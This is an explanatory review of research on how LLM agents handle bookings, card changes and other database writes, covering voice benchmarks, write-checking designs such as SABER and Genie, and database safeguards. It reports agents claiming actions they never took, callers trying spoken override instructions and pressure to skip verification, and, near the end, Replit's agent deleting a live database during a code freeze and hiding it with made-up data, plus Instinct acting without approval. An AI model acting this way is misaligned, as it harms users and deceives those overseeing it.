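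Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, measured how much it helps to check the database after an unclear reply, such as a time-out. An agent built on Gemini Flash-Lite had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, it succeeded in 16 of 25 runs when it repeated failed requests without checking, and in all 25 when code first checked whether the change had gone through. The share of runs with a duplicate action fell from 72% to 20%. The comparison overstates the benefit of the added check, because the prompt for the version without it told the agent to retry without looking, whereas strong models usually look first.

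This check would miss most false successes because it accepts any reply of "success" without reading the record. A database can return that reply after saving only some of the fields. Mansoor and colleagues warn that checking only whether a record exists also misses these partial saves, so the code has to compare every field. A check that reads the database too early can also trigger a second booking, as with the timed-out requests described earlier.

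Even a full comparison after every write misses cases where the agent never sends a write, because nothing triggers the check. To catch these cases, code would have to look for claims of success in the agent's messages and hold back any claim without a matching write in the log. The classifier's phrase lists could help find these claims, because a false alarm would only cause an extra lookup.

The second gap is a wrong value in the request. If the agent wrongly requests 18 December and the database stores that date, the request and the record match. Comparing the record with the values the customer approved would catch the error, if the customer had approved an exact date and not just "Friday". The system can also write its confirmation from the stored record instead of the conversation, so the customer sees the date that was booked.

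## Bank card changes by telephone

A telephone agent has to work out what the caller said before it can fill a slot. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such systems on the card records of a fictional bank. Simulated callers presented each system with each of 100 problems three times, for a total of 3,300 calls.

Seven of the systems are cascades, in which one model transcribes the caller's speech, a language model generates the reply and the tool calls, and a third model converts the reply to speech. The other four use a single model that takes in and produces audio.

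### Replacing a lost card

The agent, called Riley, has five tools. They find a customer, find a card by its last four digits, change a card's status, order a replacement and update a delivery. Each tool runs real SQL on a database that the test platform creates for that call. Under the bank's policy, a call about a lost card should go like this:

1. The caller gives the card's last four digits, and the agent looks up the account. It may not read anything back yet.
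2. The caller gives their name and either their address or their phone number. If the details do not match, the agent shares nothing, changes nothing and gives the caller another number to call.
3. The agent offers to freeze the lost card so that nobody else can use it.
4. The agent orders a replacement and tells the caller to expect it in 14 business days.

Each scenario has one to three pass-or-fail criteria, such as making no changes before the caller passes verification. An LLM judge reads the conversation, the log of tool calls and the rows they returned. The phone call succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

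A judge with only the transcript would accept "your card is frozen" from an agent that never used the tool to freeze it. Comparing the final database with the correct one would catch that error, but it would miss an agent reading out a customer's address before verifying the caller's identity, or ordering a replacement card before freezing the old one. A judge with records of both the agent's statements and its actions can compare them and check the order of events.

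### When the caller applies pressure

The agents completed 63.1% of calls. The lowest rate was 43.0%, for a system built entirely from Nvidia models, and the highest was 71.0%, for one built on the open-source framework Pipecat. Results varied by several points between runs, so several of the best systems are too close to rank. Agents did worst on multi-step calls, such as those involving more than one card, completing 52.2% of them. They completed 65.8% of simple calls and 73.4% of calls in which the caller tried to get around the rules.

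That last average hides large differences between scenarios, each of which produced 33 calls:

| What the caller does | Calls handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Invokes a branch manager to skip verification | 33 |
| Applies pressure as a bank employee | 32 |
| Speaks instructions meant to override the agent's rules | 32 |
| Claims to have passed verification already | 29 |
| Asks which verification detail was wrong | 13 |
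| Fails verification repeatedly | 11 |
| Tries to learn the name or address on file | 11 |
| Impatiently tries to skip the offer of a freeze | 13 |
| Demands a replacement without a freeze | 1 |

The agents nearly always resisted direct attempts to skip verification, but they were much worse at keeping information private. If an agent refuses a request and adds that the address was wrong, a fraudster learns that the other details were right and has only the address left to guess.

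The single success in the last row may partly reflect an unclear rule. Meyer and colleagues say in one place that the agent must freeze a card before replacing it, and in another that it must offer a freeze first. An agent that offers a freeze, gets a refusal and orders the new card satisfies only the second version. The 13 successes with impatient callers are better evidence of a real weakness, because in those calls the agent only had to offer the freeze. If the agent doesn't offer it, the caller still gets the new card and has no reason to complain, but whoever finds the old card may still be able to use it.

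### Announced but never done

One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement card and ordered a new one, but the log contained only the order. The database accepted the order because it was valid, and the caller might not discover the error until two cards arrived in the post.

Meyer and colleagues found at least 27 clear mismatches of this kind by reviewing the judge's explanations for 1,290 failed criteria. In 14 cases, nothing in the log supported the agent's claim. In four, a tool result contradicted it, and in nine, the agent announced something too early or misdescribed the existing records. Ten of the eleven systems had at least one such mismatch.

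The true number is probably higher, because the researchers counted a case only if the judge's explanation explicitly mentioned the mismatch. Only seven of the 27 cases came from criteria about truthfulness. In the other 20, the judge mentioned the mismatch while assessing something else. A judge assessing whether the agent froze a card can answer "no" without adding that the agent claimed to have frozen it. The review also left out criteria that passed.

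The count isn't directly comparable with the text results, where 45% to 47% of failed airline and retail tasks ended in a false success. Of the calls the judge assessed here, 1,162 failed, and at most 2.3% of those contained a counted mismatch. Advani's method searches the closing message of a failed task for claims of completion. If an agent skipped the freeze, ordered the card and ended with "Your replacement has been ordered," that method would count a false success. It would not be a mismatch here, because the statement is true.

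The test covers one task at one bank, and most of the models are small or fast. Six of the eleven systems use GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. A single LLM judge graded every call, and the researchers did not compare its grades with human labels. They work for Veris AI, which makes the simulation platform, so they have a commercial interest in this kind of testing.

### How much worse agents do by voice

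VAmoS Bench has no text version, so it cannot show how many failures come from speech. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) compares text with speech by turning 278 of Sierra's shop, airline and telephone company tasks into spoken conversations. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in text. Three voice models completed 31% to 51% with clear American speech, and 26% to 38% with varied accents, noise and interruptions. Part of the gap comes from GPT-5's ability to reason silently before it answers. GPT-4.1, a text model without this ability, completed 54%, three percentage points more than the best voice model with clear speech.

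The researchers also added each difficulty separately to the shop tasks:

| Conditions | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear American speech | 45% | 71% | 48% |
| With noise | 40% | 67% | 46% |
| With varied accents | 44% | 60% | 30% |
| With interruptions and other turn-taking | 33% | 57% | 52% |
| With all three | 30% | 45% | 39% |

Accents lowered the xAI model's score by 18 points and the Google model's by one. The voices were synthetic, so these results are only a rough guide to how well the models would serve real callers with those accents.

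Two reviewers examined 91 failed conversations and attributed 77 to the agent rather than the simulated caller. Of these, 29 came from faulty reasoning, 26 from mishearing and 12 from invented content. In one failure, an agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without making a tool call. Many of the failures would therefore remain even with better speech recognition.

Agents most often got stuck when they had to identify the caller. They got names and email addresses wrong even when the caller spelled them out letter by letter. This error is usually obvious, because a misheard name matches no account and the agent cannot continue. A misheard street in a change of address is more dangerous, because the database has no correct version of the new address to check it against and stores the wrong one.

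### One spoken value at a time

In each of the 200 tasks in *τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026), the agent asks a customer for one value missing from their record and stores it. A program then checks whether the stored value is exactly right. A text agent passed all 200 tasks. The four voice set-ups stored the right value under all three test conditions (regular, noisy, and with frequent interruptions) in only 14% to 41% of tasks.

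By the same measure, the voice agents succeeded on 60% of dates, 47% of phone numbers and 43% of times, but only 30% of personal names, 10% of addresses, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medication names. Dates and phone numbers follow strict formats, which narrows the possibilities. Medication names come from a fixed list, but the agents did not have it.

The agents' first version of a value was wrong in 42% to 69% of cases, depending on the model. When an agent read a wrong value back to the caller or asked for its spelling, it ended up with the right value only 24% to 37% of the time. The simulated callers were designed to spell accurately and correct faulty read-backs, so most of these failures came from how the agents handled the corrections. They often repeated the original error or invented a new value.

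The case for asking about doubtful slots is weaker if the agent repairs only 24% to 37% of the errors it checks. In the earlier example of a booking with a 5% chance of a $60 error, a question could prevent an expected loss of up to $3. At these repair rates, it would prevent an expected loss of only $0.72 to $1.11, which is about what the question costs.

A stricter prompt required agents to have the value spelled or read back, correct it and get confirmation before saving. This raised the share of tasks passed under all three conditions by 14 to 31 percentage points, but the best system still passed only 54%. It also made each call 21 to 28 seconds longer.

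As in text, errors add up across slots. In calls with three fields, 75% of individual values were right, but only 53% of calls had all three right. Under the stricter procedure, checking each field before moving on and letting the agent retry raised the share of fully correct calls from 64% to 82%. Such a check is possible only when the company has something to compare the value with, as it does for an existing customer's date of birth but not for a new email address.

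### Why word error rate is a poor guide

Developers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of words that the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and $N$ is the number of words spoken. Word error rate counts every word equally. If a transcript of a 200-word call has one wrong word, the booking code, its word error rate is only 0.5%, but the code is useless. A transcript of the same call that omits 20 instances of "um" and "please" has a rate of 10%, but every slot can still be right.

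Slot values are also harder to recognize than most words. The rest of a sentence often helps identify an ordinary word but rarely reveals whether a code contains a B or a D. Lee, Pyo and colleagues (2026) note in *SpokenUS* that people hesitate more when giving precise information such as names and phone numbers. They also tend to split long numbers over several turns and sometimes revise a part they have already given.

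A more useful measure is the share of names, codes and dates that the system transcribes correctly. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) used this measure in a test of twelve voice systems on 213 tasks in airline service, healthcare staff administration and IT support. Across the seven cascades, it correlated with task completion at 0.93. Systems that got less than 70% of these items right completed 37% of tasks on average, compared with 60% for the others. Seven systems is a small sample, and those with better transcription may also have had better language models.

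Models that take in audio directly don't need a transcript, but they still make errors. In the same test, a French accent lowered task completion by an average of 10 points for cascades but caused no significant loss of accuracy for speech-to-speech models. However, the xAI model that lost 18 points to accents in the shop tasks also works directly from audio. Hacioglu, Manjunath and Stolcke (2025), in *SpeechLLMs for Large-scale Contextualized Zero-shot Slot Filling*, also found gaps in accuracy and robustness when such models filled slots.

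Errors can also occur when the agent speaks. If it mispronounces one letter of a confirmation code, the database and the tool log are still correct, but the caller writes down the wrong code. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that the caller cannot detect this from context.

### Corrections and spelled-out codes

Even a good transcript leaves the model to work out which value the speakers settled on. Jain and Kumar (2026), in *Entity Exchange in the Wild*, gave 16 language models transcripts of 6,387 real calls between customers and contact-centre staff. Each model had to extract one item, such as an order number or a pickup time. The researchers used manually labelled transcripts to limit the effect of speech recognition errors. The best model, GPT-5.2, was right 70.4% of the time. The average over all 16 depended heavily on how the speakers had arrived at the value:

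| What happened in the conversation | Correct values |
|---|---|
| Someone stated the value once | 56.3% |
| Someone repeated it to confirm | 56.4% |
| The speaker corrected it | 32.1% |
| The other person changed it | 34.0% |
| It changed without any word of correction | 27.0% |

The value changed in one of the last three ways in about 21% of the calls. In one call, a speaker read out a number ending in 454, then apologized and replaced those three digits with 5458669. The model's answer mixed the withdrawn digits with the corrected ones.

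Spelling a value with code words, a common remedy for mishearing, also caused errors. After "J as in Jack E as in Echo A as in Alpha", one model wrote JAE instead of JEA. On average, the models got only 30.7% of such values right. Values given in pieces, such as one digit at a time, were no less accurate overall than values given all at once. However, 20.0% of the values given in pieces had wrong, missing or swapped characters, compared with 3.5% of those given all at once.

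A prompt that warned the models about common mistakes raised accuracy on self-corrected values from 32.1% to 41.1%, but it also made them leave more fields empty when the conversation contained a value. In a database, an empty field can be better than a wrong digit because it can prompt the system to ask the caller again. The models in this test read the transcripts after the calls, so they could not ask.

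### Forms filled in during patient calls

A company that fills in forms from live calls reports far lower error rates. Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, describe Polaris, a system from Hippocratic AI that talks to patients by telephone. It collects contact details, preferences and answers to set questions as follows:

1. During the call, the system identifies which question the patient is answering and proposes a value. It uses only the most recent part of the conversation, so that an earlier remark does not end up in the wrong field.
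2. For high-stakes fields such as names, phone numbers, medications and dates, the agent repeats the value and stores it only if the patient confirms it.
3. After the call, the system searches the full transcript and proposes a second set of values. This can recover an answer that the patient gave before the question came up.
4. A final step compares the two sets and either chooses a value or marks the field as unresolved.

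Human reviewers checked every field in a random 2.5% of calls. In one period in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% of fields and found at least one error in 0.58% of calls. In another, they corrected 0.17% of fields and found at least one error in 0.44% of calls. In 60% of the calls with errors, the cause was speech recognition or the surrounding software rather than the form-filling model.

These are the company's own figures, and they are not directly comparable with the test results above. A form may contain many easy questions, and reviewers who start from the system's answer may miss some mistakes. The speech recognizer can also use details already on file, such as the patient's address, which the agents in the tests had to capture from scratch. Still, the checks seem to help a lot, as the company reports a form-filling error rate of 15.0% for its main model alone and 0.5% for the complete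 system.

The confirmation step depends on recognizing very short replies, which are easy to mishear. A system may transcribe a patient's "no" as "now", or the Spanish "sí" as the letter C. Polaris compares each one-word reply with similar-sounding words and chooses the one that best fits the conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues report that this reduced errors in such replies from 2.4% to 0.2%.

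They also found that in 0.49% of the scheduling interactions they audited, the agent told the patient that it had booked an appointment when it had not. The rate fell to 0.13% when software checked the scheduling system during the call and corrected the agent. Further checks caught the remaining cases within minutes of the call, so staff could phone those patients before they turned up.

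## Checking a change before it is made

Reading a record back reveals an error only after the database has changed. By then the agent may have cancelled a flight or charged a card, so several designs check each write before it runs and let reads run unchecked. In SABER, from Amazon, a language model chooses every action, but the user has to approve each write. In Genie Worksheets, from Stanford University, the model only interprets the user's messages and phrases the replies, while fixed code determines what to ask and when to write to the database.

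### How much one extra write matters

In *SABER* (2025), Cuadron, Yu and colleagues first asked which of an agent's steps cause its failures. They took runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks and separated mutating steps, which change the database or something else the user can see, from other steps, such as lookups. They then compared each run with a successful run on the same task. The first step where a failed run differs from the successful one is its "decisive deviation". For example, suppose a user asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline does not allow. Both runs look up the reservation. The successful run then explains the rule, but the failed run cancels the flight, and that cancellation is its decisive deviation.

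The first difference between two runs is not always the cause of the failure, because a harmless extra lookup may come before the real mistake. The statistical test therefore used a simpler measure. Let $M$ be the number of writes in a run and $M^*$ the number in the successful run. The distance is $|M - M^*|$, and the researchers calculated a second distance for the other steps in the same way. A regression then estimated how much each additional unit of distance reduced the odds of success, which are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure:

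| Model | Airline, writes | Airline, other steps | Shop, writes | Shop, other steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87% | 4% | 65% | 1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 91% | 11% | 55% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 19% | 92% | 9% |

The largest reductions for writes were 96% for the airline and 92% for the shop. The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.

A 96% cut in the odds of success lowers the probability of success by less than 96%. If an agent succeeds on a task 80% of the time, its odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. One extra or missing write multiplies the odds by 0.04, which lowers them to 0.16 and the probability to 0.16/1.16, or about 14%. One extra lookup multiplies the odds by 0.81, which lowers them to 3.24 and the probability to about 76%.

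Much of this contrast follows from how τ-bench grades tasks. An extra write usually changes the final database, while an extra lookup does not. If a bad lookup leads to an unnecessary write, the regression attributes most of the damage to the write. The distance also does not account for values, so a booking for 18 December instead of 11 December has a distance of zero because both runs contain one write.

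The results still support checking each write before it is made, because an earlier mistake can damage the database only through a write. Writes made up 14% to 18% of all steps, so most steps would need no check.

### A question before every write

SABER adds a second, auxiliary model to the agent:

1. The main model proposes an action.
2. The auxiliary model decides whether the action would change anything. If not, the action runs at once.
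3. If it would, the auxiliary model describes the proposed change in plain language and asks the user to confirm it.
4. The user's answer joins the conversation, and the main model chooses its next action, which may be the same write or a different one. This action runs without another question.

The auxiliary model also repeats the most important rules to the main model before a database write. In long conversations, it replaces earlier parts with summaries and retrieves only those relevant to the user's latest message.

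Because the question describes the proposed tool call, it can reveal a wrong date. A user who asked for "Friday" would see "a table for five on 18 December" and could object. The fourth step is a weak point, however, because if the user objects and the main model then sends another wrong date, that booking goes through. The researchers chose this rule to keep an agent from asking for confirmation forever.

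They tested SABER on a corrected version of τ-bench, averaging three runs:

| Model | Airline, without SABER | Airline, with SABER | Shop, without SABER | Shop, with SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 58.5% | 78.2% | 66.9% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 82.0% | 81.4% | 83.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.1% | 80.3% | 82.3% | 81.0% |

The weakest model gained the most, while Claude did slightly worse on the shop tasks. With Qwen on the airline tasks, the reminders and the questions each added about 10 points, and together about 20. On the shop tasks, either one alone raised the success rate above 80%, but the two together reached only 77.7%. The airline gain also depended on the auxiliary model, and was about half as large when Qwen3-Thinking checked its own actions.

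SABER needs extra model calls, and the user has to answer a question before every write. Another language model played the user in these tests. The gains would probably be smaller with real users, who miss many errors in confirmations.

The check also depends on the auxiliary model recognizing every write. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a safer system in which developers label each tool as a read or a write in advance. A weaker model can run reads without waiting for a review, but any action labelled as a write must be reviewed first. When the system also held back replies to the customer on τ²-bench, calls to the stronger model more than tripled and quality did not improve.

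### The booking on a worksheet

Genie does not let the model decide when to write. As Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*, a developer lists the fields that a task needs, the conditions under which the agent should ask for them, and the actions that follow. The model translates each message into changes to the fields, and later turns the code's instructions into a reply. A simplified worksheet for the restaurant booking might look like this (the example is invented):

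```
Field        Type         Ask for it when
restaurant   Restaurant   always
date         date         always
time         time         always
people       int          always
card         str          people >= 8
phone        str          always
confirm      confirm      all other required fields are full

Action when complete: create_booking(...)
```

The booking then proceeds as follows:

1. The user asks for The House on Friday at half past seven for four people. The model fills in the restaurant, 2026-12-11, 19:30 and 4.
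2. Code checks that each value has the right type. It skips the card because four is less than eight, finds that the phone number is missing, and tells the model to ask for it.
3. The user gives a number and adds that a cousin is coming. The model fills in the phone number and changes 4 to 5. Code checks the card condition again, and it still does not apply.
4. Only the confirmation is missing, so code tells the model to read back the values and ask for approval.
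5. The user agrees, and code calls `create_booking` with the stored values.

The model cannot book without the user's agreement and the phone number. It also receives the current worksheet and only one previous turn, so an outdated "four people" is less likely to influence a later step. But if the model had written the wrong date, 2026-12-18, in the first step, every later step would have run the same way. Like a fixed schema, the worksheet accepts any valid date, so only the user could catch the error, when the agent read back the values.

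Joshi and colleagues tested Genie with 62 people, who used either Genie with GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4 Turbo calling the tools directly. The table shows how many reached their goal:

| Task | GPT-4 Turbo alone | With Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Reserve a restaurant | 54.5% | 91.6% |
| Submit a university support ticket | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Enrol in courses | 10.0% | 80.0% |
| All tasks | 21.8% | 82.8% |

With only about ten people per system in each task, the difference for restaurants could be due to chance, but the other two differences are too large to be explained that way. GPT-4 Turbo alone sometimes submitted requests too early or without asking for confirmation.

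On StarV2, a benchmark that scores how well a system chooses its next action, Genie with GPT-4 Turbo scored 82.5 in banking and 83.4 in trip planning, while GPT-4 Turbo alone scored 55.1 and 42.7. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, Genie scored 82.5 and 80.5. Both models are old, and current ones follow instructions much better, so Genie's advantage is probably smaller now.

Genie misread about 6% of the restaurant users' messages. A conversation had roughly eight turns, so if errors were independent, only about 60% of conversations ($0.938^8$) would have had no errors. Yet 91.6% of users got their reservation. Errors may have clustered in a few conversations, but users probably also corrected some of them, since Genie restates its interpretation of a question and asks for confirmation before it acts.

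### Rules that get in the way

Other designs also use code to control the procedure. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) describes a system in which experts write the procedure as a program and the model handles only limited subtasks within it. Such programs take work to write and can be too rigid for some users. In Genie's ticket task, about a fifth of the errors occurred because the agent could not continue after a user refused to give information that the worksheet required.

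A language model can help write the flowcharts and databases that these systems use. *Orchestration-Free Customer Service Automation* (2026) describes building service agents by hand as time-consuming, so it derives flowcharts from past conversations between customers and staff. In *Text-to-SQL Task-oriented Dialogue Ontology Construction*, Vukovic, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) had a model design the database. The model compared each conversation in turn with the existing tables and added tables, columns and values where needed. A person would still need to check the results, because an error in a table or flowchart can affect every later customer.

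Newer models may also follow a procedure well enough without such control. *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same flowcharts, given either whole in the prompt or one step at a time through LangGraph, a popular framework for controlling agents. Each setup handled 200 simulated conversations per task. With the whole flowchart in the prompt, the model failed in 11.5% of travel bookings, 0.5% of technical support conversations and 5.0% of insurance claims. With LangGraph, the rates were 24.0%, 9.0% and 17.0%. Putting the whole flowchart in the prompt cost 1.3 to 1.4 times as much, because every call included it.

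These results are weaker evidence against Genie than they appear. The LangGraph version had the model choose the path at each branch, and many of the insurance failures came from wrong choices there, whereas Genie runs its conditions as code. In addition, a language model graded the transcripts, so an agent that announced a booking without making one could have scored well.

A test that did check the database also found that tight control can lower success. In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026), Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues used the τ-Knowledge banking tasks to compare free agents with a state machine, which is code that moves the conversation through fixed phases and allows only certain tools in each. When the prompt contained the necessary documents, the state machine lowered success for all five models tested, with statistically significant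 drops for four. DeepSeek-v4-Pro fell from 46.2% to 20.0%. The effect was smaller when agents had to search for the documents themselves, but they all did badly in that condition.

The state machine did not enforce its most important rule, which was to verify the customer's identity before any write. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the agent broke this rule in 4.4% of tasks with the state machine and 4.3% without it. The code checked identity when the conversation entered the phase for making changes, so if it identified the phase incorrectly, the agent could write to the database without verifying the customer.

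The researchers then removed the phases and attached the same rule to the write tools. If the agent called one before verifying the customer, code blocked the call and returned an instruction to verify first. This made early writes impossible, so none of the 467 writes ran too early. The average cost per task rose from 0.9 to 2.2 cents. The success rate was 49.0% and did not fall, which is the more useful finding, although the test covered one model and ran each task once.

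Clear written instructions, by contrast, raised the share of writes with the right arguments in all ten combinations of model and search method, for example from 72.2% to 79.0% for DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the documents supplied. Overall success did not rise, because a typical task needed eight correct writes. As with the eight slots of a booking, a small improvement in each write may not be enough to make all eight correct.

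### Small checks on single actions

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) applied this approach to the airline rules in τ²-bench. Before a write, a short program reads the relevant records and either allows the change or rejects it with a reason. One such program checks whether the fare, timing and insurance permit a cancellation. They tested four of these checks on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. Without the checks, 78% of the model's failures left wrong data in the database and produced no tool error.

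The checks raised the success rate from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five attempts rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. In one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with the checks handled this correctly in all 16 attempts because the checks used the stored reservation, not what the customer said. Agents without them succeeded at most once in 16 attempts. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this gain comes from a single experiment and is barely distinguishable from chance.

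A check's accuracy depends on how its rule is written. The cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly, but only two of the baggage check's 42 blocks were correct. A rule like the baggage one would turn away customers with legitimate requests. Even after a correct block, the agent can still fail, because it has to find a permitted action. In one task, the checks blocked the agent repeatedly and it failed all five attempts.

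The same method did not help in the shop, where the success rate fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The shop's tools already block many forbidden changes, such as cancelling an order that is no longer pending.

### What the database can refuse

Databases have protections of their own, which work whichever program sends the request.

A constraint is a rule that every stored row must satisfy. If a restaurant's database allows only one booking per table, date and time, it rejects a second party for the same table, and the agent gets an error it can report. Constraints can also rule out a party of zero or a date in the wrong format. A foreign key is a constraint that connects two tables. Every booking has to refer to a restaurant that exists, so the database refuses to delete The House while it still has bookings. (Developers can instead have the database delete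 those bookings too, which is far riskier when an agent sends the command.)

A language model is a poor substitute for such rules. In *Can Language Models Enable In-Context Database?*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) asked models to act as a database. Each model received a list of SQL commands and had to give the result of the last one. If that command changed the data, the model had to answer "Succeed" or "Fail", and the researchers compared its answer with a real database's response. In one example in the paper, a model accepts a deletion that violates a foreign key constraint.

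The scoring gave equal weight to commands that should succeed and commands that should fail, so a model that always answered "Succeed" would have scored 50%. After a history of 100 commands, the best score on deletions was 56.2%, from a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 55.8% on deletions and 86.9% on insertions. Newer models would probably do better, but a real database enforces the rule every time. An agent that tries to work out from the conversation whether a deletion is safe is doing a similar task to the tested models, often with less information.

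A transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. Suppose the user wants to move their table from Friday to Saturday, and the system deletes the old booking before it creates the new one. If Saturday is full, the second step fails and the user is left with no table. If both steps are in one transaction, the database restores the Friday booking. This prevents half-finished changes, but if the request contains the wrong Saturday and a table is free, the transaction still goes through.

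An ordinary transaction cannot undo a sent email or a payment made through another company. *Cordon* (2026) extends transactions to agents by holding such outside effects until the end of the task. The system then checks all the proposed changes together and either releases or cancels them all. Similarly, in *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's work counts as complete only if it meets the conditions of the task. For a booking, those conditions would have to include the right date. If the system took the date from the same misreading as the agent, the booking would pass the check with the wrong date.

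An idempotency key makes a repeated request take effect only once. This prevents the duplicates that follow a time-out, and also those that occur when the network delivers one request twice. The second kind is harder to notice because the agent receives an ordinary success message. Li found that strong models ended up with a duplicate in 74% of runs with this kind of double delivery. The agent has to attach the key to the first request, before anything has gone wrong. When every write accepted a key and code attached it automatically, agents performed every action exactly once in 99% of runs.

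A badly chosen key can cause a tool to ignore a correction. In *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the system calculates the key from selected fields of the request. If the same key arrives again within 24 hours, the tool returns the first result without acting on the new request. If a developer leaves the party size out of the calculation, a user who books for four and then asks for a new booking for five would get the first result back, and the restaurant would still expect four. The simulated billing service in Li's tests follows a safer convention from the payment company Stripe, which rejects a repeated key if the other details have changed.

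### Ways to undo a change

The remaining protections can make an error easier to repair, but they do not prevent it. With soft deletion, the database marks a row as deleted but keeps it. If an agent cancels a stranger's booking, the row stays marked until somebody notices the error. Staff can then remove the mark and recover the date, party size and phone number, though they may not be able to recover the table if another party has since booked it. Every search must also exclude marked rows, or an agent may tell a customer that a cancelled booking is still active.

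A compensating action is an operation that reverses the effect of an earlier one, such as a refund after a charge. Developers use it when a task involves several companies and no single transaction can cover them all. For a trip, the system might book a flight, then a hotel, then a car. If no car is available, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. This sequence of steps with matching reversals is called a saga.

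Compensation can itself fail. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that it is a separate operation with its own permissions and dependencies. For example, a hotel may refuse the cancellation or charge a fee. Some systems ask a language model to work out which operation reverses another and what inputs it needs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that the model can make these up, and the attempted repair could then damage another record.

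Some effects cannot be reversed. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it, because the customer still paid twice for a time. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions in advance by whether the system can reverse them fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorization for the last group. An undo tool also helps only if someone knows that a change needs undoing, and agents often don't tell the user about a doubtful change.

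None of these protections stops the booking for 18 December. The restaurant exists, the table is free, the request arrives once and the transaction completes. Another customer might want a table for five at The House on that date, and their request to the database could be identical except for the phone number. Any rule that rejected the mistaken booking would therefore also reject the correct one. Telling the two apart requires knowing what this customer wants. That information is in the conversation, which the model misread, or must come from the customer, who can still object if the agent reads back the full date.

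## Errors in deployed assistants and who bears the loss

A wrong booking in the tests cost nobody anything because the customers and their money were simulated, but in real use someone has to pay for it. The best-documented public cases come from a programming tool and personal assistants, not customer-service systems, but they involve the same kinds of database write.

### A live database deleted during a code freeze

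In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with Replit, whose agent writes and runs programs in response to chat messages. Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for software entrepreneurs (The Register, *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database*, 2025). He had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway (Nolan, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, 2025).

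The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. According to Lemkin, it also made up reports and user data to hide the damage (SFist, 2025). In chats that he posted and Tom's Hardware quoted, the agent admitted, when he pressed it, that it had run database commands without permission. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

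The claim about recovery was false. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Lemkin seems to have believed the agent at first, but he later tried the rollback and got his data back, according to the engineer Vanlightly. If he had kept believing the agent, he would have given up on data he could restore.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible" and offered a refund, as California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports. Replit also began separating the agent's development database from the live one. This protects data much better than a code freeze announced in a chat, because it works even when the model fails to follow its instructions.

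### Instinct's unapproved actions

Instinct is a personal assistant that acts for its user on other companies' systems. Constantin reported in *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent* (2026) that it can phone restaurants and that its developer raised $1 billion at a $10 billion valuation.

In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes using Instinct to draft a reply to a company's press representative. Instinct sent the email before he had approved the final text, though this did no particular harm. Bhatia then told Instinct always to ask for permission, but a model can ignore such an instruction, as Replit's agent ignored the code freeze.

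The reports about bookings are less certain. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) relays two of them from users' posts on X. One user reportedly asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight before showing the cost. A man in Los Angeles reportedly had to pay a $200 cancellation fee for a restaurant booking he had not authorized. Without the logs, it is hard to tell what the users asked for or which step went wrong.

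If the flight report is accurate, the user wanted to look up the cancellation terms, which is a read operation, but the assistant cancelled the ticket, which is a delete. An airline's system would have little reason to block this, because customers may cancel their own tickets. If the airline shows the terms only after a customer starts to cancel, looking them up and cancelling would also begin with the same steps.

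In October 2026, another user, the software engineer Alex Wennerberg, was trying out Instinct when more than 20 new listings quickly appeared on his eBay account. Gazetteer SF's *Thanks to AI assistants* (2026) reports that eBay suspected a hacker, removed the listings, reset his password and locked the account. It is unclear whether Wennerberg had asked for the listings, so Instinct may not have made a mistake. The speed of the listings probably triggered eBay's checks, but a single listing with the wrong price would have looked normal.

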